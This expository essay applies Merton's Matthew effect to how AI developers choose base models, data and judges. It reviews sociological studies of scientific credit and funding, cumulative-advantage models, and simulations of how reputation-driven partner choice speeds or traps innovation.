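# The Matthew Effect in AI Development: How Reputation Shapes Which Models, Data and Judges Others Learn From

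## The Matthew effect in science and what it would predict for AI

The Matthew effect is the tendency of people who are already recognised to receive more recognition, attention or resources than others of equal merit. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton described it among scientists in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) and named it after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, "unto every one that hath shall be given". Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are in a comparable position because they regularly choose whose models to build on, whose data to train with and whose judgements to trust, and they cannot test every candidate first. If they rely on reputation instead, well-known sources may shape a growing share of later systems, even if better ones are available.

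### Credit and attention among scientists

Merton's main evidence came from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. She spoke to 41 of the 56 laureates then living in the United States, according to her later book, *Scientific Elite*. The laureates repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit, and unknown ones too little, for comparable work. They said that when scientists of unequal standing publish a paper together, readers remember the famous name, even if it is listed last. They also said that when two scientists make the same discovery independently, the better-known one usually gets the credit. Early in his career, one physicist saw famous colleagues praised for things he had also worked out, and later he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas.

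In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton explained why joint papers and duplicate discoveries matter. Unequal credit is evidence of a Matthew effect only if the contributions are equally good, and these cases come close to meeting that condition. He gave the example of two papers by Richard Lewontin, a population geneticist, and J. L. Hubby, a biochemical geneticist, who did the work together. They published the papers back to back in the same journal and alternated the order of their names. The paper with Lewontin's name first received about 525 citations, and the other about 310. Lewontin was better known among the papers' readers, and both men attributed the gap to this. However, the papers were not perfectly matched. Hubby's described a method and Lewontin's gave the results of applying it, and readers may cite results more often whoever the author is.

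Merton called the laureates' testimony "presumptive evidence" and gave it weight because they were describing a pattern that had benefited them. But the testimony was based on memory, and studies that held the work fixed while varying the author's name came later. Credit for the idea is itself an example of the effect, as Merton eventually acknowledged that he had drawn so heavily on Zuckerman's interviews that she should have been his co-author.

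Recognition can be unequal without any bias. The French Academy has forty seats, so in any talented generation it must leave out people as good as its members. Merton used the phrase "the 41st chair" for the position of those left out, who included Descartes, Pascal, Molière and Proust. The same happens with the Nobel Prize, which Mendeleev and the bacteriologist Oswald Avery never won. A fixed number of places separates people of nearly equal merit, and others then treat them differently. Bucchi, in *The Joys and Sorrows of the Matthew Effect*, recounts how a British committee turned down a funding request from the chemist Harold Kroto in 1996. Two hours later the Swedish academy announced his Nobel Prize, and the committee gave him the money.

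Merton also argued that the effect may help science as a whole, because scientists cannot read everything and a famous name helps good work get noticed. One study he cited found that any one chemist reads about half of 1 percent of the articles in chemistry journals. In another, the author's identity accounted for 15 to 23 percent of psychologists' choices of what to read. Readers who expect a paper to be important also read it more carefully and get more out of it, so the expectation is partly self-fulfilling. Merton presented this as a hypothesis and knew of no study that had tested it directly. He also saw that a name could bias how a paper was judged. The British Association for the Advancement of Science once rejected a manuscript that had lost its author's name, then found merit in it on learning that the author was the physicist Lord Rayleigh.

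### Masters and apprentices

Reputation also affects who trains whom. Merton reported that 34 of 55 American laureates had worked as young scientists under a total of 46 Nobel winners. Six universities granted 22 percent of American doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69 percent of the doctorates that went to future laureates. By those figures, their doctoral graduates were about eight times as likely to win a Nobel Prize as those from other American universities.

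Teaching and selection both help explain why eminent teachers have eminent students. The laureates credited their teachers, and said they had mostly learned taste from them, meaning a sense of which problems were worth years of work. But the most promising students also go to the most famous places, which are good at spotting them. The twelve leading universities gave faculty jobs to 70 percent of the future laureates they had trained, against 28 percent of their other graduates. The 69 percent therefore reflects both teaching and selection, and perhaps also the extra resources and credit that come with a famous institution. The figures show that a few institutions hold a large share, but not how much each cause contributes to it. The same difficulty arises with AI models, where a popular base model may be popular simply because it is good.

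### How an early lead can grow

Cumulative advantage means that an early lead makes later gains more likely, so the lead grows. A scientist's early success can bring a better post, which brings equipment and able colleagues, and these make further success more likely. The Matthew effect can strengthen this process by adding undeserved credit at each step, but a scientist's lead can also grow because their work actually improves.

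The historian of science Derek de Solla Price gave the idea a mathematical form in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). In his simplest version, each scientist is represented by an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Drawing red counts as a success, and the ball is put back with another red one. Drawing black ends the game for that urn. The chance of success is 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one success and 3/4 after two. Out of 1,000 urns, about 500 will have at least one success, 100 will have at least nine, and 10 will have at least 99. Because the urns started out identical, all of this inequality comes from compounding luck. Price also noted that failure in his scheme brings no penalty beyond the missed gain, whereas in the gospel verse Merton used, those who have little lose even that.

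Preferential attachment is the corresponding rule for networks, in which the more links a member already has, the more likely it is to get the next one. Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999), used the simplest form, in which a member with twice as many links is twice as likely to get the next one. They showed that when a network keeps adding members under this rule, a few members become very highly connected hubs while most have few links. Members that join early have a large advantage. In the model, a member that joined at step 5 will on average have a little over four times as many links as one that joined at step 95. As the network grows, that ratio stays the same, but the difference in the number of links keeps increasing.

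Merton defined cumulative advantage so that gaps widen only "until dampened by countervailing processes". He guessed that these processes might include gifted young scientists leaving a department full of stars to get out of their shadow, smaller universities concentrating their money on a single field, and governments deliberately spreading funds around. The evidence he reviewed on whether gaps widen was mixed. One study of American scientists found more inequality in both publications and citations among older groups than among younger ones. A later study, which followed the same cohorts of chemists and biochemists over time, found that inequality increased in publications but not in citations.

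### Selection strength

A single formula covers all of these cases. Suppose that source j has reputation r_j, which might be its number of citations, downloads or past successes. The probability of choosing it is

P(j) = r_j^γ / Σ_l r_l^γ

where the sum runs over all the available sources. Gallarta-Sáenz, Pérez-Martínez and Gómez-Gardeñes (2023), in *Emergence of innovations in networked populations with reputation-driven interactions*, used this rule to choose partners in a simulated population. The exponent γ (gamma) is the selection strength, which sets how steeply the chance of being chosen rises with reputation. The table below works out the probabilities for three sources with reputations of 4, 2 and 1. Its last column gives the long-run result in a growing network where reputation is the number of links a source already has, a case that Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz solved in *Connectivity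 of Growing Random Networks* (2000).

| γ | Chance of choosing each source | Long-run result in a growing network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | Reputation plays no part and choice is random |
| 0.5 | 45%, 32%, 23% | Leaders gain more links than others, but their proportional lead shrinks |
| 1 | 57%, 29%, 14% | Leaders keep their proportional lead and a few large hubs form |
| 1.5 | 68%, 24%, 8% | Nearly every newcomer links to the same source |

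The last column depends on feedback. If reputation is fixed, so that being chosen today does not change r_j tomorrow, even a high γ produces only a constant bias, with the favourite getting the same large share in every round.

It is also hard to infer γ from a snapshot. A power law is a distribution in which very large values are rare but much less rare than a bell curve would allow, and researchers often take one as a sign of the Matthew effect. Perc (2014), in *The Matthew effect in empirical data*, warns that many other processes generate power laws, and that measuring preferential attachment takes data over time, showing how fast each member gains links given how many it already has. Krapivsky and colleagues ran into this problem with a set of 783,339 papers. The most cited paper had 8,904 citations, which fits a γ of about 0.86 and a variant of the γ = 1 case equally well. Even with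 data over time, the Matthew effect is hard to separate from quality, because a better source will also gain links faster.

### Where AI developers choose a source

Developers train a language model in stages, each starting from the result of the one before, and most stages involve a choice of source. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and the developer chooses whose text to use. Some of that text is now machine-generated, so the developer must also choose what generates it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of six open models, reports about ten trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining data. Pretraining produces a base model, and a developer who does not want to pay for this stage can start from someone else's. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), for example, presents a training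 recipe developed on the existing Nemotron models. Post-training then shapes how the model follows instructions, reasons and behaves, using methods that include further training on selected examples and rewards for good outputs (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Here the developer chooses datasets and often a teacher, meaning a model whose outputs serve as the examples. *Instella* (2025) describes a small model whose developers took its instruction data from five named outside collections. Finally, the developer chooses whose feedback to trust: human raters, an AI judge that scores answers, or another laboratory's record of preferred answers, which Instella's developers used. Reputation matters least where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding.

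### Four predictions

Applied to these choices, the argument gives four predictions.

1. At equal quality, developers and AI systems choose the better-known source more often.
2. Being chosen improves a source's later capability, or its chance of being chosen again.
3. Gaps between sources widen over time.
4. A moderate preference for reputation speeds progress, while a strong preference narrows the range of approaches and can slow it.

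The first applies Merton's original claim to models and datasets. Testing it requires comparing models or datasets of equal quality, or changing only the name, because usage figures alone cannot show whether it is true.

For the second, the route is less obvious in AI than it is for people. A young scientist who wins a good post learns from it, but the weights of a published base model stay the same however many people download them. The advantage has to return another way. Users may write tools and guides that make the model easier to choose next time, or its developer may use the money and attention to build a better successor. Without such a path, there is concentration but no cumulative advantage.

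The third prediction depends on how the gap is measured. With γ between zero and one, the leader's margin in number of links grows while its proportional lead shrinks. The limits Merton described may also work differently in AI. A professor can supervise only so many students, whereas any number of developers can copy a model. But a model may lose its place to a newer one within months, far sooner than a laureate loses a reputation.

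The fourth prediction comes from the simulations by Gallarta-Sáenz and colleagues, in which weak or moderate preference for reputation led to discoveries sooner than random pairing did, and excessive preference left most of the population with little knowledge to contribute. Merton warned that deference to authority can hold back knowledge, but he did not propose a best level of preference for reputation.

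## Tests on human scientists and audiences

The Matthew effect would produce a very unequal distribution of citations or grants, but talent alone can produce one too. Suppose that research takes ten steps and that skill at each step multiplies the value of the others. A scientist who is 20 percent better than average at every step then produces about six times as much as an average one (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2). A gap between scientists can also widen over time without the Matthew effect. If one scientist writes four good papers a year and another writes two, the gap grows from two papers to twenty over a decade, even if readers never look at the names. Perc notes that the absence of a highly skewed distribution would be better evidence against the Matthew effect than its presence is for it.

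Concentration is easy to measure, but proving that reputation gives an advantage requires varying reputation while holding quality fixed. Experiments can do this directly, while studies of real careers have to look for chance events that changed a scientist's reputation but barely affected the quality of their work.

### One music market, run many times

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 people could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Each world's counts started from zero. Because the worlds had the same songs and similar audiences,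 comparing them could show how differently the same market might turn out. The researchers measured a song's quality by its downloads among people who saw no counts.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in random order and then ranked by downloads. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, report that participants in the first version had about a 20 percent chance of listening to the most popular song and a 7 percent chance of listening to one of average popularity. When the songs were ranked, the chances were almost 50 percent and about 5 percent. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs are downloaded equally and 1 when one song gets all the downloads, ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the worlds of the first version and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second. Among people in the second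 version who saw no download counts, it was 0.19.

The hits also differed from world to world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs of any given quality had a wide range of outcomes. When Salganik and Watts repeated the ranked version with 2,930 mostly older participants, they found similar inequality, though some of the successful songs were different. Ranking the songs also put the popular ones at the top of a long list, so some of the extra inequality may come from their position on the page.

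*Leading the Herd Astray*, a related experiment with 12,207 participants, reversed the counts so that the least popular song appeared most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed these experiments and argued that such errors usually fade. He split the downloads in each of the original sixteen worlds into an earlier and a later half. In fifteen of them, popularity matched quality more closely in the later half. In the reversed markets, he looked at the 20 pairs in which a worse song had swapped counts with a better one, and in every pair the better song was regaining ground when the experiment ended.

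His explanation is that an inferior option can keep its lead only if the next person's chance of choosing it is at least as high as its share of past choices. Under the formula for selection strength, this means that γ must be at least 1 when two options are equally good. With γ at 0.5, an option with 90 percent of past choices gets only 75 percent of the next ones, so its lead shrinks. People in the experiments he reviewed generally fell short of the threshold. In one, participants saw other people's guesses about which of two urns a ball had come from, then made their own. When about 90 percent of the earlier guesses were wrong, 77 percent of participants repeated the mistake, and when 64 percent were wrong, 57 percent did.

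However, van de Rijt limited his argument to cases where an unpopular option remains just as easy to find and just as useful. That holds for a song on a website, but an unpopular base model may be less useful than one whose users have written tools and guides for it.

### The same work under different names

A paper takes much longer to judge than a song, which gives readers more reason to rely on the author's name. Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested this with a paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, a junior colleague with 42. They asked about 3,300 researchers to review it, naming only Smith, only Inoua or neither. According to *Pandora's Box*, 38.5 percent agreed to review the paper when they saw Smith's name, 30.7 percent when they saw no name and 28.5 percent when they saw Inoua's.

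People who agree to review a paper because of a famous name may also review it more generously. To avoid this problem, the researchers randomly assigned the three versions to reviewers who had accepted an invitation that named no author. Of these reviewers, 23 percent recommended rejection when the paper carried Smith's name, compared with 48 percent when it carried no name and 65 percent when it carried Inoua's. The text was the same, so the name caused the difference. This is the cleanest evidence that reputation affects judgement, though it comes from one paper and an extreme contrast between authors. The experiment also tested a single decision, so it cannot show whether an advantage grows.

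Evidence of the same pattern in computer science is weaker. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* uses data on 21,535 articles to compare 71 leading conferences. Newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of its papers if reviewers could see the authors' names. But conferences that hide names may differ from the others in ways that also affect newcomers.

Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014), in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, tested whether scientists' existing papers receive more citations when the scientists become more prominent. They studied biomedical scientists appointed as investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious position that comes with generous funding. The funding could improve a scientist's later papers but not those already published, so the researchers compared citations to papers published before the appointment with citations to similar papers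 by scientists who were not appointed. The appointment raised citations, but the increase was small and short-lived. It was larger when the quality of a paper was uncertain and when the scientist had been less prominent beforehand.

This design depends on how well the papers match. The institute may have chosen scientists whose work was about to become more influential, and a scientist's new papers may lead readers to the old ones. Either would inflate the estimated effect of status, so the true effect may be even smaller. The difference from the reviewing experiment probably reflects how much other information people had. A reviewer sees a new manuscript with no track record, but a reader deciding whether to cite an older paper can see how others have used it.

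### Just above and just below a funding cutoff

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch programme that ranks recent PhDs by review score and funds everyone above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff have nearly identical scores, so luck largely determines which of them win. The researchers compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

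The early grant was worth €250,000. Later, 26 percent of the narrow winners won a mid-career grant, compared with 10 percent of the narrow losers. Not counting the early grant, the winners had received about €40,000 more than the losers after four years and €180,000 more after eight. They were also more likely to become full professors (28 percent compared with 19 percent). Yet winning produced no visible jump in publications or citations, so better output does not seem to explain the growing gap in funding.

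Part of the gap arose because fewer losers applied for the mid-career grant: 40 percent did, compared with 59 percent of the winners. This implies that about 25 percent of the losers who applied succeeded, compared with about 44 percent of the winners who applied. If the losers had applied as often as the winners but kept their own success rate, about 15 percent of them would have won a grant instead of 10 percent, closing roughly 30 percent of the gap. If the additional applications had succeeded at the winners' rate, they would have closed about half of it.

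The rest could be due to panels favouring people who had already won. But winners also had time and money to prepare a better proposal, and the winners and non-winners who chose to apply again may no longer have been comparable. The cutoff shows that winning caused later success, but not how much of that success came from recognition.

*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025), a larger replication, found a much smaller effect across 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Near the cutoff, 20 percent of those who had won early funding later won again, against 18 percent of those who had not. The researchers estimated about a 9 percent chance that there was no positive effect. In a model covering all applicants, earlier winners were more likely to apply again within five years (36 percent against 29 percent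 for an applicant of average quality), but they did not reliably get better review scores. This suggests that who reapplies matters more than favouritism by reviewers. However, the study followed people only within the same funder, so a rejected scientist who applied elsewhere looks the same as one who gave up.

In Britain, too, scientists who won early-career awards later had more research income but, overall, did not publish more or receive more citations than those who lost. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, studied 814 finalists for awards from the Medical Research Council. Among women, winners were cited more than losers. The income figures may include the award itself. The researchers lacked the complete review scores needed to compare people around a cutoff, so they weighted the two groups to match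 on traits such as age, earlier publications and previous funding. This weighting cannot account for anything the panel noticed that is missing from those records.

### Does a setback help?

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 623 who narrowly missed one. Missing out raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system over ten years by an estimated 12.6 percentage points. But those who stayed did better than the winners. In the first five years, 16.1 percent of their papers were among the top 5 percent most cited in their field and year, against 13.3 percent of the winners' papers. The difference was similar in the next five years. The losers received about $290,000 less per person from the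 NIH than the winners in the first five years. That gap disappeared in the next five, whereas the Dutch funding gap kept growing.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the losers did better only because rejection had driven out the weaker scientists among them. They removed winners with few highly cited papers until both groups had lost the same share of people. The remaining losers still did better than the remaining winners, and they concluded that the setback itself had probably improved the losers' work.

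Traag and colleagues showed why this test may not be enough. If winners reapply regardless of how their research is going, but losers reapply only when theirs is going exceptionally well, the losers who return will be an exceptional group. Even if researchers remove many weak winners, there may not be enough equally exceptional winners to compare with these losers. In Traag and colleagues' own data, losers who reapplied had more citations than winners who reapplied, but among all the original applicants, winners and losers had nearly the same citation impact. One referee pointed out that the advantage among returning losers seemed to come from just one of the six funders, in Austria.

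Selection therefore seems a better explanation than the idea that failure makes scientists stronger. The finding that rejection drives people out is better supported, and it matters for any study of AI models because comparing only models still in use, or developers still releasing them, would leave out those that lost early and disappeared.

### Mentors and protégés

Most of these studies concern judges choosing work or people, but *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) relates more closely to the pairing of students with mentors. Using records of nearly 40,000 scientists and more than 1.1 million papers, it compares students whose mentors later won a major prize with students whose mentors had similar records but did not. Students of the future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win prizes, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or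 become highly cited. They did best when they worked on original topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentors.

These students trained before their mentors won, so the prize could not have attracted them. Matching also makes it less likely that the mentors' better publication records or more successful fields explain the students' success. Ma and colleagues suggest that the mentors passed on an ability, not visible in their own earlier records, to produce and communicate outstanding research.

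But matching can only balance what the records contain. Ambitious students may have recognised an unusually good mentor years before a prize committee did, and mentors may have chosen students for qualities that publication lists don't show. The timing also doesn't rule out help after the award, when a famous mentor can nominate former students for prizes and introduce them to influential people. The study gives good evidence that who trains whom predicts success, but it cannot separate the effect of teaching from the effects of selection and later sponsorship.

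Choosing partners by reputation can also reward people who deserve it. *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games* (Tsvetkova, 2021) distinguishes how unequal people's payoffs are from how well they match people's behaviour. In its simulations, information about past conduct could widen the gap in payoffs when people could choose their partners and many of the others never cooperated. This information almost always made payoffs better reflect how cooperative people had been. Data from nine experiments partly supported these predictions.

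### What a convincing test in AI needs

A convincing test in AI would compare sources of equal quality but different reputation, and follow them over time. The easiest way to ensure equal quality is to present the same model or dataset under different names, as the reviewing experiment did with a paper. Two models with equal benchmark scores are a weaker match, because developers may care about reliability, cost or licence terms, which the scores do not measure.

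To test whether reputation affects choices, the difference in reputation should come from something unrelated to quality. A researcher could randomly change the developer or download count shown for a model, or compare models that narrowly made a featured list with those that narrowly missed it. If people or AI systems then favour the better-known source, reputation has affected their choice.

To establish cumulative advantage, the researcher would also have to follow all the original sources, including those that developers later abandoned, for long enough to see whether an early lead grows or fades. Running several parallel markets would help, because one market cannot show whether another source could have won. This should be easier with AI agents than with people, since a researcher can start every market with copies of the same agents.

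## A model of innovation when partners are chosen by reputation

Choosing partners by reputation affects what a community discovers, as well as who gets ahead in it. If everyone works with the same few experts, useful knowledge may build up quickly, but fewer people try anything else. Gallarta-Sáenz and colleagues studied this trade-off by simulating a population whose members make discoveries by combining what they know. Their model predicts that a moderate preference for reputation speeds progress, while a strong one can slow it.

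The simulation developed from a laboratory game. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016), students mixed ingredients to invent a remedy for a virtual virus. *Hunter-gatherer multilevel sociality accelerates cumulative cultural evolution* (Migliano, Battiston and colleagues, 2020) replaced the students with simulated agents. Gallarta-Sáenz and colleagues then let the agents choose partners by reputation.

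### Two lines of invention

The population has 1,000 agents, who all start out knowing the same six items. Two items are worth 1.0 each, two are worth 0.8 each and two are worth 0.6 each. An agent's score is the total value of the items it knows, so every agent starts at 4.8. At each step, two agents meet and combine three items, two from one agent and one from the other. Agents are twice as likely to draw an item that is worth twice as much.

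Only two of the 20 possible combinations of three from the six starting items work. One produces the first invention of line A, and the other produces the first invention of line B. Each is worth 4.8, as much as all the starting items together. Combining the first invention with the right pair of items produces the second in the same line, worth 10.9, and combining the second with the right pair produces the third, worth 18.8. The two lines are independent until the final discovery, which requires the second and third inventions of one line and the third of the other. The researchers measured how long each population took to make this discovery.

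When a pair makes a discovery, both partners learn it, and so does everyone directly linked to either of them in a social network. This copying is free and always accurate. In the main version of the model, agents have six links on average, placed at random. The links determine only who else learns a discovery, and an agent's partner can come from anywhere in the population.

Even with random partners, these rules can trap a population in one line. Suppose agents draw the three items one after another without repeats. Two beginners then have about a 5 percent chance of drawing the combination that starts line B. If both already know the first invention of line A, they use it so often that the chance falls to about 0.4 percent. For two agents that have completed line A and know nothing of line B, it is about 1 in 20,000. But if an agent that has completed only line A meets one that has completed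 only line B, they have about a 21 percent chance of making the final discovery in that meeting. The population therefore does best when different agents develop the two lines separately and then meet.

### Three ways to choose a partner

At each step, the simulation picks one agent, i, at random. The researchers compared three rules for choosing its partner, j, from the other agents:

- **Random choice:** P(j) = 1 / (N − 1), where N is the number of agents.
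- **Choice by connections:** P(j) = k_j^γ / Σ_l k_l^γ, where k_j is the number of links agent j has in the social network.
- **Choice by score:** P(j) = s_j(t)^γ / Σ_l s_l(t)^γ, where s_j(t) is agent j's score at time t.

The sums run over every agent except i, and γ is the selection strength. Links stay fixed, so choosing partners by connections favours the same agents throughout. When partners are chosen by score, an agent with a high score takes part in more meetings, which gives it more chances to make discoveries and raise its score further. Because this rule builds in cumulative advantage, the simulation cannot be evidence that cumulative advantage exists among people or AI developers.

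The score is also a perfect measure of what an agent knows. An agent chosen for its score is therefore more knowledgeable, so its popularity is not a Matthew effect in Merton's sense. Choice by connections is closer to his idea, because if two agents are equally knowledgeable, the one with more connections gets more partners. The researchers included it for situations where agents cannot see what others know and judge them by their prominence instead.

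An agent that has completed one line has a score of 4.8 + 4.8 + 10.9 + 18.8 = 39.3, about 8.2 times a beginner's. Raising that ratio to the power γ gives the odds that another agent will choose it over any given beginner. The table also shows the share of choices that would go to such experts if there were 1 or 14 of them among 1,000 agents.

| γ | Odds over a given beginner | Share of choices, 1 expert | Share of choices, 14 experts |
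|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 to 1 | 0.8% | 10% |
| 1.4 | 19 to 1 | 1.9% | 21% |
| 3 | 549 to 1 | 35% | 89% |

The last column matters because a discovery reaches both partners and their neighbours, or about 14 agents in this network. The column somewhat overstates the concentration, because some neighbours will have missed earlier inventions and have lower scores. Even so, at γ=3, 1.4 percent of the population can receive most of the choices.

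### How much preference is too much?

With γ at 1, choice by score led to the final discovery much sooner than random choice. Choice by connections was only slightly faster than random. Gallarta-Sáenz and colleagues then varied γ from 0 to 3.5, running 20,000 simulations at each value. With choice by score, the average time kept falling as γ rose well beyond 1, reached its minimum at a γ between 1.4 and 3, and then increased.

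The average time was the same at γ=1.4 and γ=3, but most runs finished sooner at γ=3 because the few experts met often and advanced quickly. In the other runs, the experts got stuck in one line and the rest of the population got stuck with them. These runs took long enough to cancel out the time saved in the faster ones. A strong preference for reputation was therefore risky, though it would have looked like an improvement to someone who saw only a typical run.

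To check this explanation, the researchers measured how unevenly each population's knowledge was split between the two lines. They took the share of agents that knew each invention in line A, subtracted the share that knew its counterpart in line B, and weighted the differences by the inventions' values. At γ=3, more runs combined a large imbalance with a long delay. The average imbalance also began to rise near the γ at which discovery was fastest. These results fit the idea that strong preference slows discovery by trapping populations in one line, but the researchers did not test it separately, for example by forcing some agents to keep working on the neglected line.

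Strong preference also left fewer agents with advanced knowledge. In further runs, the simulation continued after the final discovery. Advanced inventions initially spread faster at γ=3 than at γ=1.4, but soon fewer agents had them at γ=3, and the gap persisted. The final discovery eventually spread widely in both cases. It could appear even when most agents were stuck in one line, as long as a minority kept advancing in the other.

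The exception was a social network dominated by hubs, of the kind that Barabási and Albert's preferential attachment produces. With random partners, this network was slower than the one with randomly placed links. But once γ rose above 1, choosing partners by how many connections they had in the hub network became the fastest combination of all. As γ rose further, the average time stayed close to its minimum.

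According to Gallarta-Sáenz and colleagues, this happens because a few hubs can quickly make the final discovery once most meetings involve them, which makes up for the runs that get trapped. Two features of the model probably help. Hubs hear about discoveries from many parts of the network, so they are more likely to know both lines. The number of links is also fixed, so an early success in line A does not attract more partners to the agents that made it. Concentration on a few members therefore does not always slow discovery, and it seems to do less damage when those members are well placed to collect different ideas and their popularity does not depend on the success of one approach.

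### The same problem with human players

Derex and Boyd's experiment shows that people can fall into the same kind of trap. They put 144 students into 24 groups of six and gave each student 72 attempts to improve a remedy. As in the simulation, two separate lines of ingredients led to better remedies, and the best remedies required ingredients from both.

In 12 groups, every player saw the other five players' mixtures and scores after each attempt. In the other 12, players worked in pairs and saw only their partner's results for the first 36 attempts. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three attempts.

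| Groups that reached the third invention | Fully connected (of 12) | Split into pairs (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| In line A | 6 | 11 |
| In line B | 4 | 8 |
| In both lines | 0 | 7 |

All seven groups that completed both lines then combined them. The experiment was small, but a difference of seven groups to none would arise by chance only about once in 200 experiments like this one.

The fully connected groups did better at first. When someone found a useful new ingredient, other players who could see it adopted it within two attempts almost 70 percent of the time. This helped the group advance along one line but made a beginner's mixture from the other line look like a waste of an attempt. Fully connected groups reached their best remedy after only 35 attempts on average, while they were still ahead, and then stopped improving.

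Separation didn't always preserve variety. In three of the five split groups that failed, all the pairs happened to follow the same line. In the other two, pairs began on different lines, but after a visit the less successful pair switched to the more successful line before anyone could combine the two.

The experiment varied who could see whose results, but not how strongly the players preferred success. It supports the claim that copying successful people can trap a group, but it does not test whether there is a best value of γ. The players also did not choose whom to work with, so it is unknown whether they would have favoured successful partners strongly enough to cause the delays seen at γ=3.

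### Does progress require more than one line?

The most important assumption in the simulation is that two lines must be combined. If one line were enough, starting the other would be a distraction, and the runs in which experts advanced quickly would be the best ones. Derex and Boyd discuss an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, in which groups searched a map for the highest reward and better-connected groups did better. Players could jump to any point on the map, so those who settled on a mediocre spot could still reach better ones.

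In *Divide and conquer*, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) varied this assumption. They simulated 600 people who move up a branching tree of inventions, where each invention leads to two more. People copy others in their own group, sometimes with errors, and occasionally visit other groups. A setting called r determines how many different inventions a person must know before making a more advanced one. To improve on an invention at level five of the tree, a person needs five inventions when r is 1, and can get them all from a single branch. They need eight when r is 1.3 and 13 when r is 1.6, both more than a single branch can supply.

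When one branch was enough, an undivided population reached the most complex inventions. At r=1.3, five groups of 120 did best, and at r=1.6, ten groups of 60 did. Sixty groups of ten never did best, because groups that small kept losing complex inventions through copying errors. Frequent visits between groups removed much of the benefit of dividing the population, since everyone came to know the same things.

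These results also help with another weakness of the model by Gallarta-Sáenz and colleagues, which contains only six inventions before the final discovery. The tree in *Divide and conquer* has no upper limit, and a lack of variety can still hold a population back. However, Derex and colleagues varied how the population was divided, and nobody in their model preferred partners with a better reputation. Their results make the trap more plausible in a larger world of inventions, but they don't show how strong a preference for reputation would be too strong.

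Agents in the model by Gallarta-Sáenz and colleagues also know what each item is worth but don't know which combinations will work. *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (2025) describes simulated agents that learn from past successes to predict which items will combine well. Such knowledge might help agents stuck in one line find the other sooner than they would by blind trial. It could also make it harder for them to leave their line if all their past successes came from it.

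### How much of the trap comes from free copying?

In the simulation, everyone linked to a discoverer immediately learns the discovery. Migliano and colleagues showed how much this kind of sharing can matter. They recorded contacts among Agta hunter-gatherers in the Philippines and ran their simulation on the resulting networks, one with 53 adults in forest camps and one with 37 on the coast. Each agent had one turn per round to pick a partner.

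| Who learns of a discovery | Forest network: average rounds to final discovery | Coastal network: average rounds to final discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone (fully connected comparison) | 510 | 699 |
| All of the discoverers' contacts | 177 | 517 |
| Only contacts who are close relatives | 61 | 99 |

Less sharing led to faster discovery because families could keep working on different lines. Agents from different families or camps could still meet and combine what they knew.

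Cantor, Chimento and colleagues (2021), in *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution*, found that how discoveries spread can matter more than who is connected to whom. When agents broadcast each discovery to all their contacts, fully connected populations were an estimated 65 percent slower than populations with sparse random links. When agents shared knowledge with only one contact at a time, the difference was 3 percent. Both figures come from a statistical model of the logarithm of time, so they show the contrast better than the number of rounds. With one-to-one sharing, even a fully connected population could keep developing two lines of discoveries, because a discovery in one line took time to reach everyone.

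Slower copying might therefore weaken the trap in the model by Gallarta-Sáenz and colleagues as well. But a strong preference for reputation could partly undo this protection, since agents would keep seeking out the same experts and pick up their approach one meeting at a time. Cantor and colleagues did not test this, because their model did not include choice by reputation. They also found that networks divided into groups within groups often reached the final discovery fastest when knowledge passed between two agents at a time, but were slow to spread it to the rest of a large population. The best network therefore depends on whether the goal is to make a discovery or to have most people use it.

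### When good options look bad

A community can also settle on the wrong approach when there is nothing to combine. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled scientists choosing between two treatments, one of which works slightly more often. Each scientist uses the treatment that looks better so far, then learns from their own results and those of their contacts. If early trials of the better treatment go badly by chance, everyone in a fully connected community may abandon it, and nobody then collects the data that would correct the mistake. In a sparser network, some scientists have not seen the poor results and keep testing the better treatment.

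The community needs what Zollman calls transient diversity, in which scientists pursue different options long enough to test them properly and then agree. Poor communication or very firm beliefs can preserve this diversity, but with both, the community may never agree.

Zollman's scientists are misled by chance results, unlike the agents in the innovation model by Gallarta-Sáenz and colleagues, who know exactly how much their partners know. The benefit Zollman found in sparse networks also depends on the settings of his model. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) showed that this benefit appears mainly when the problem is hard, for instance because the two options are nearly equal or each scientist has little data.

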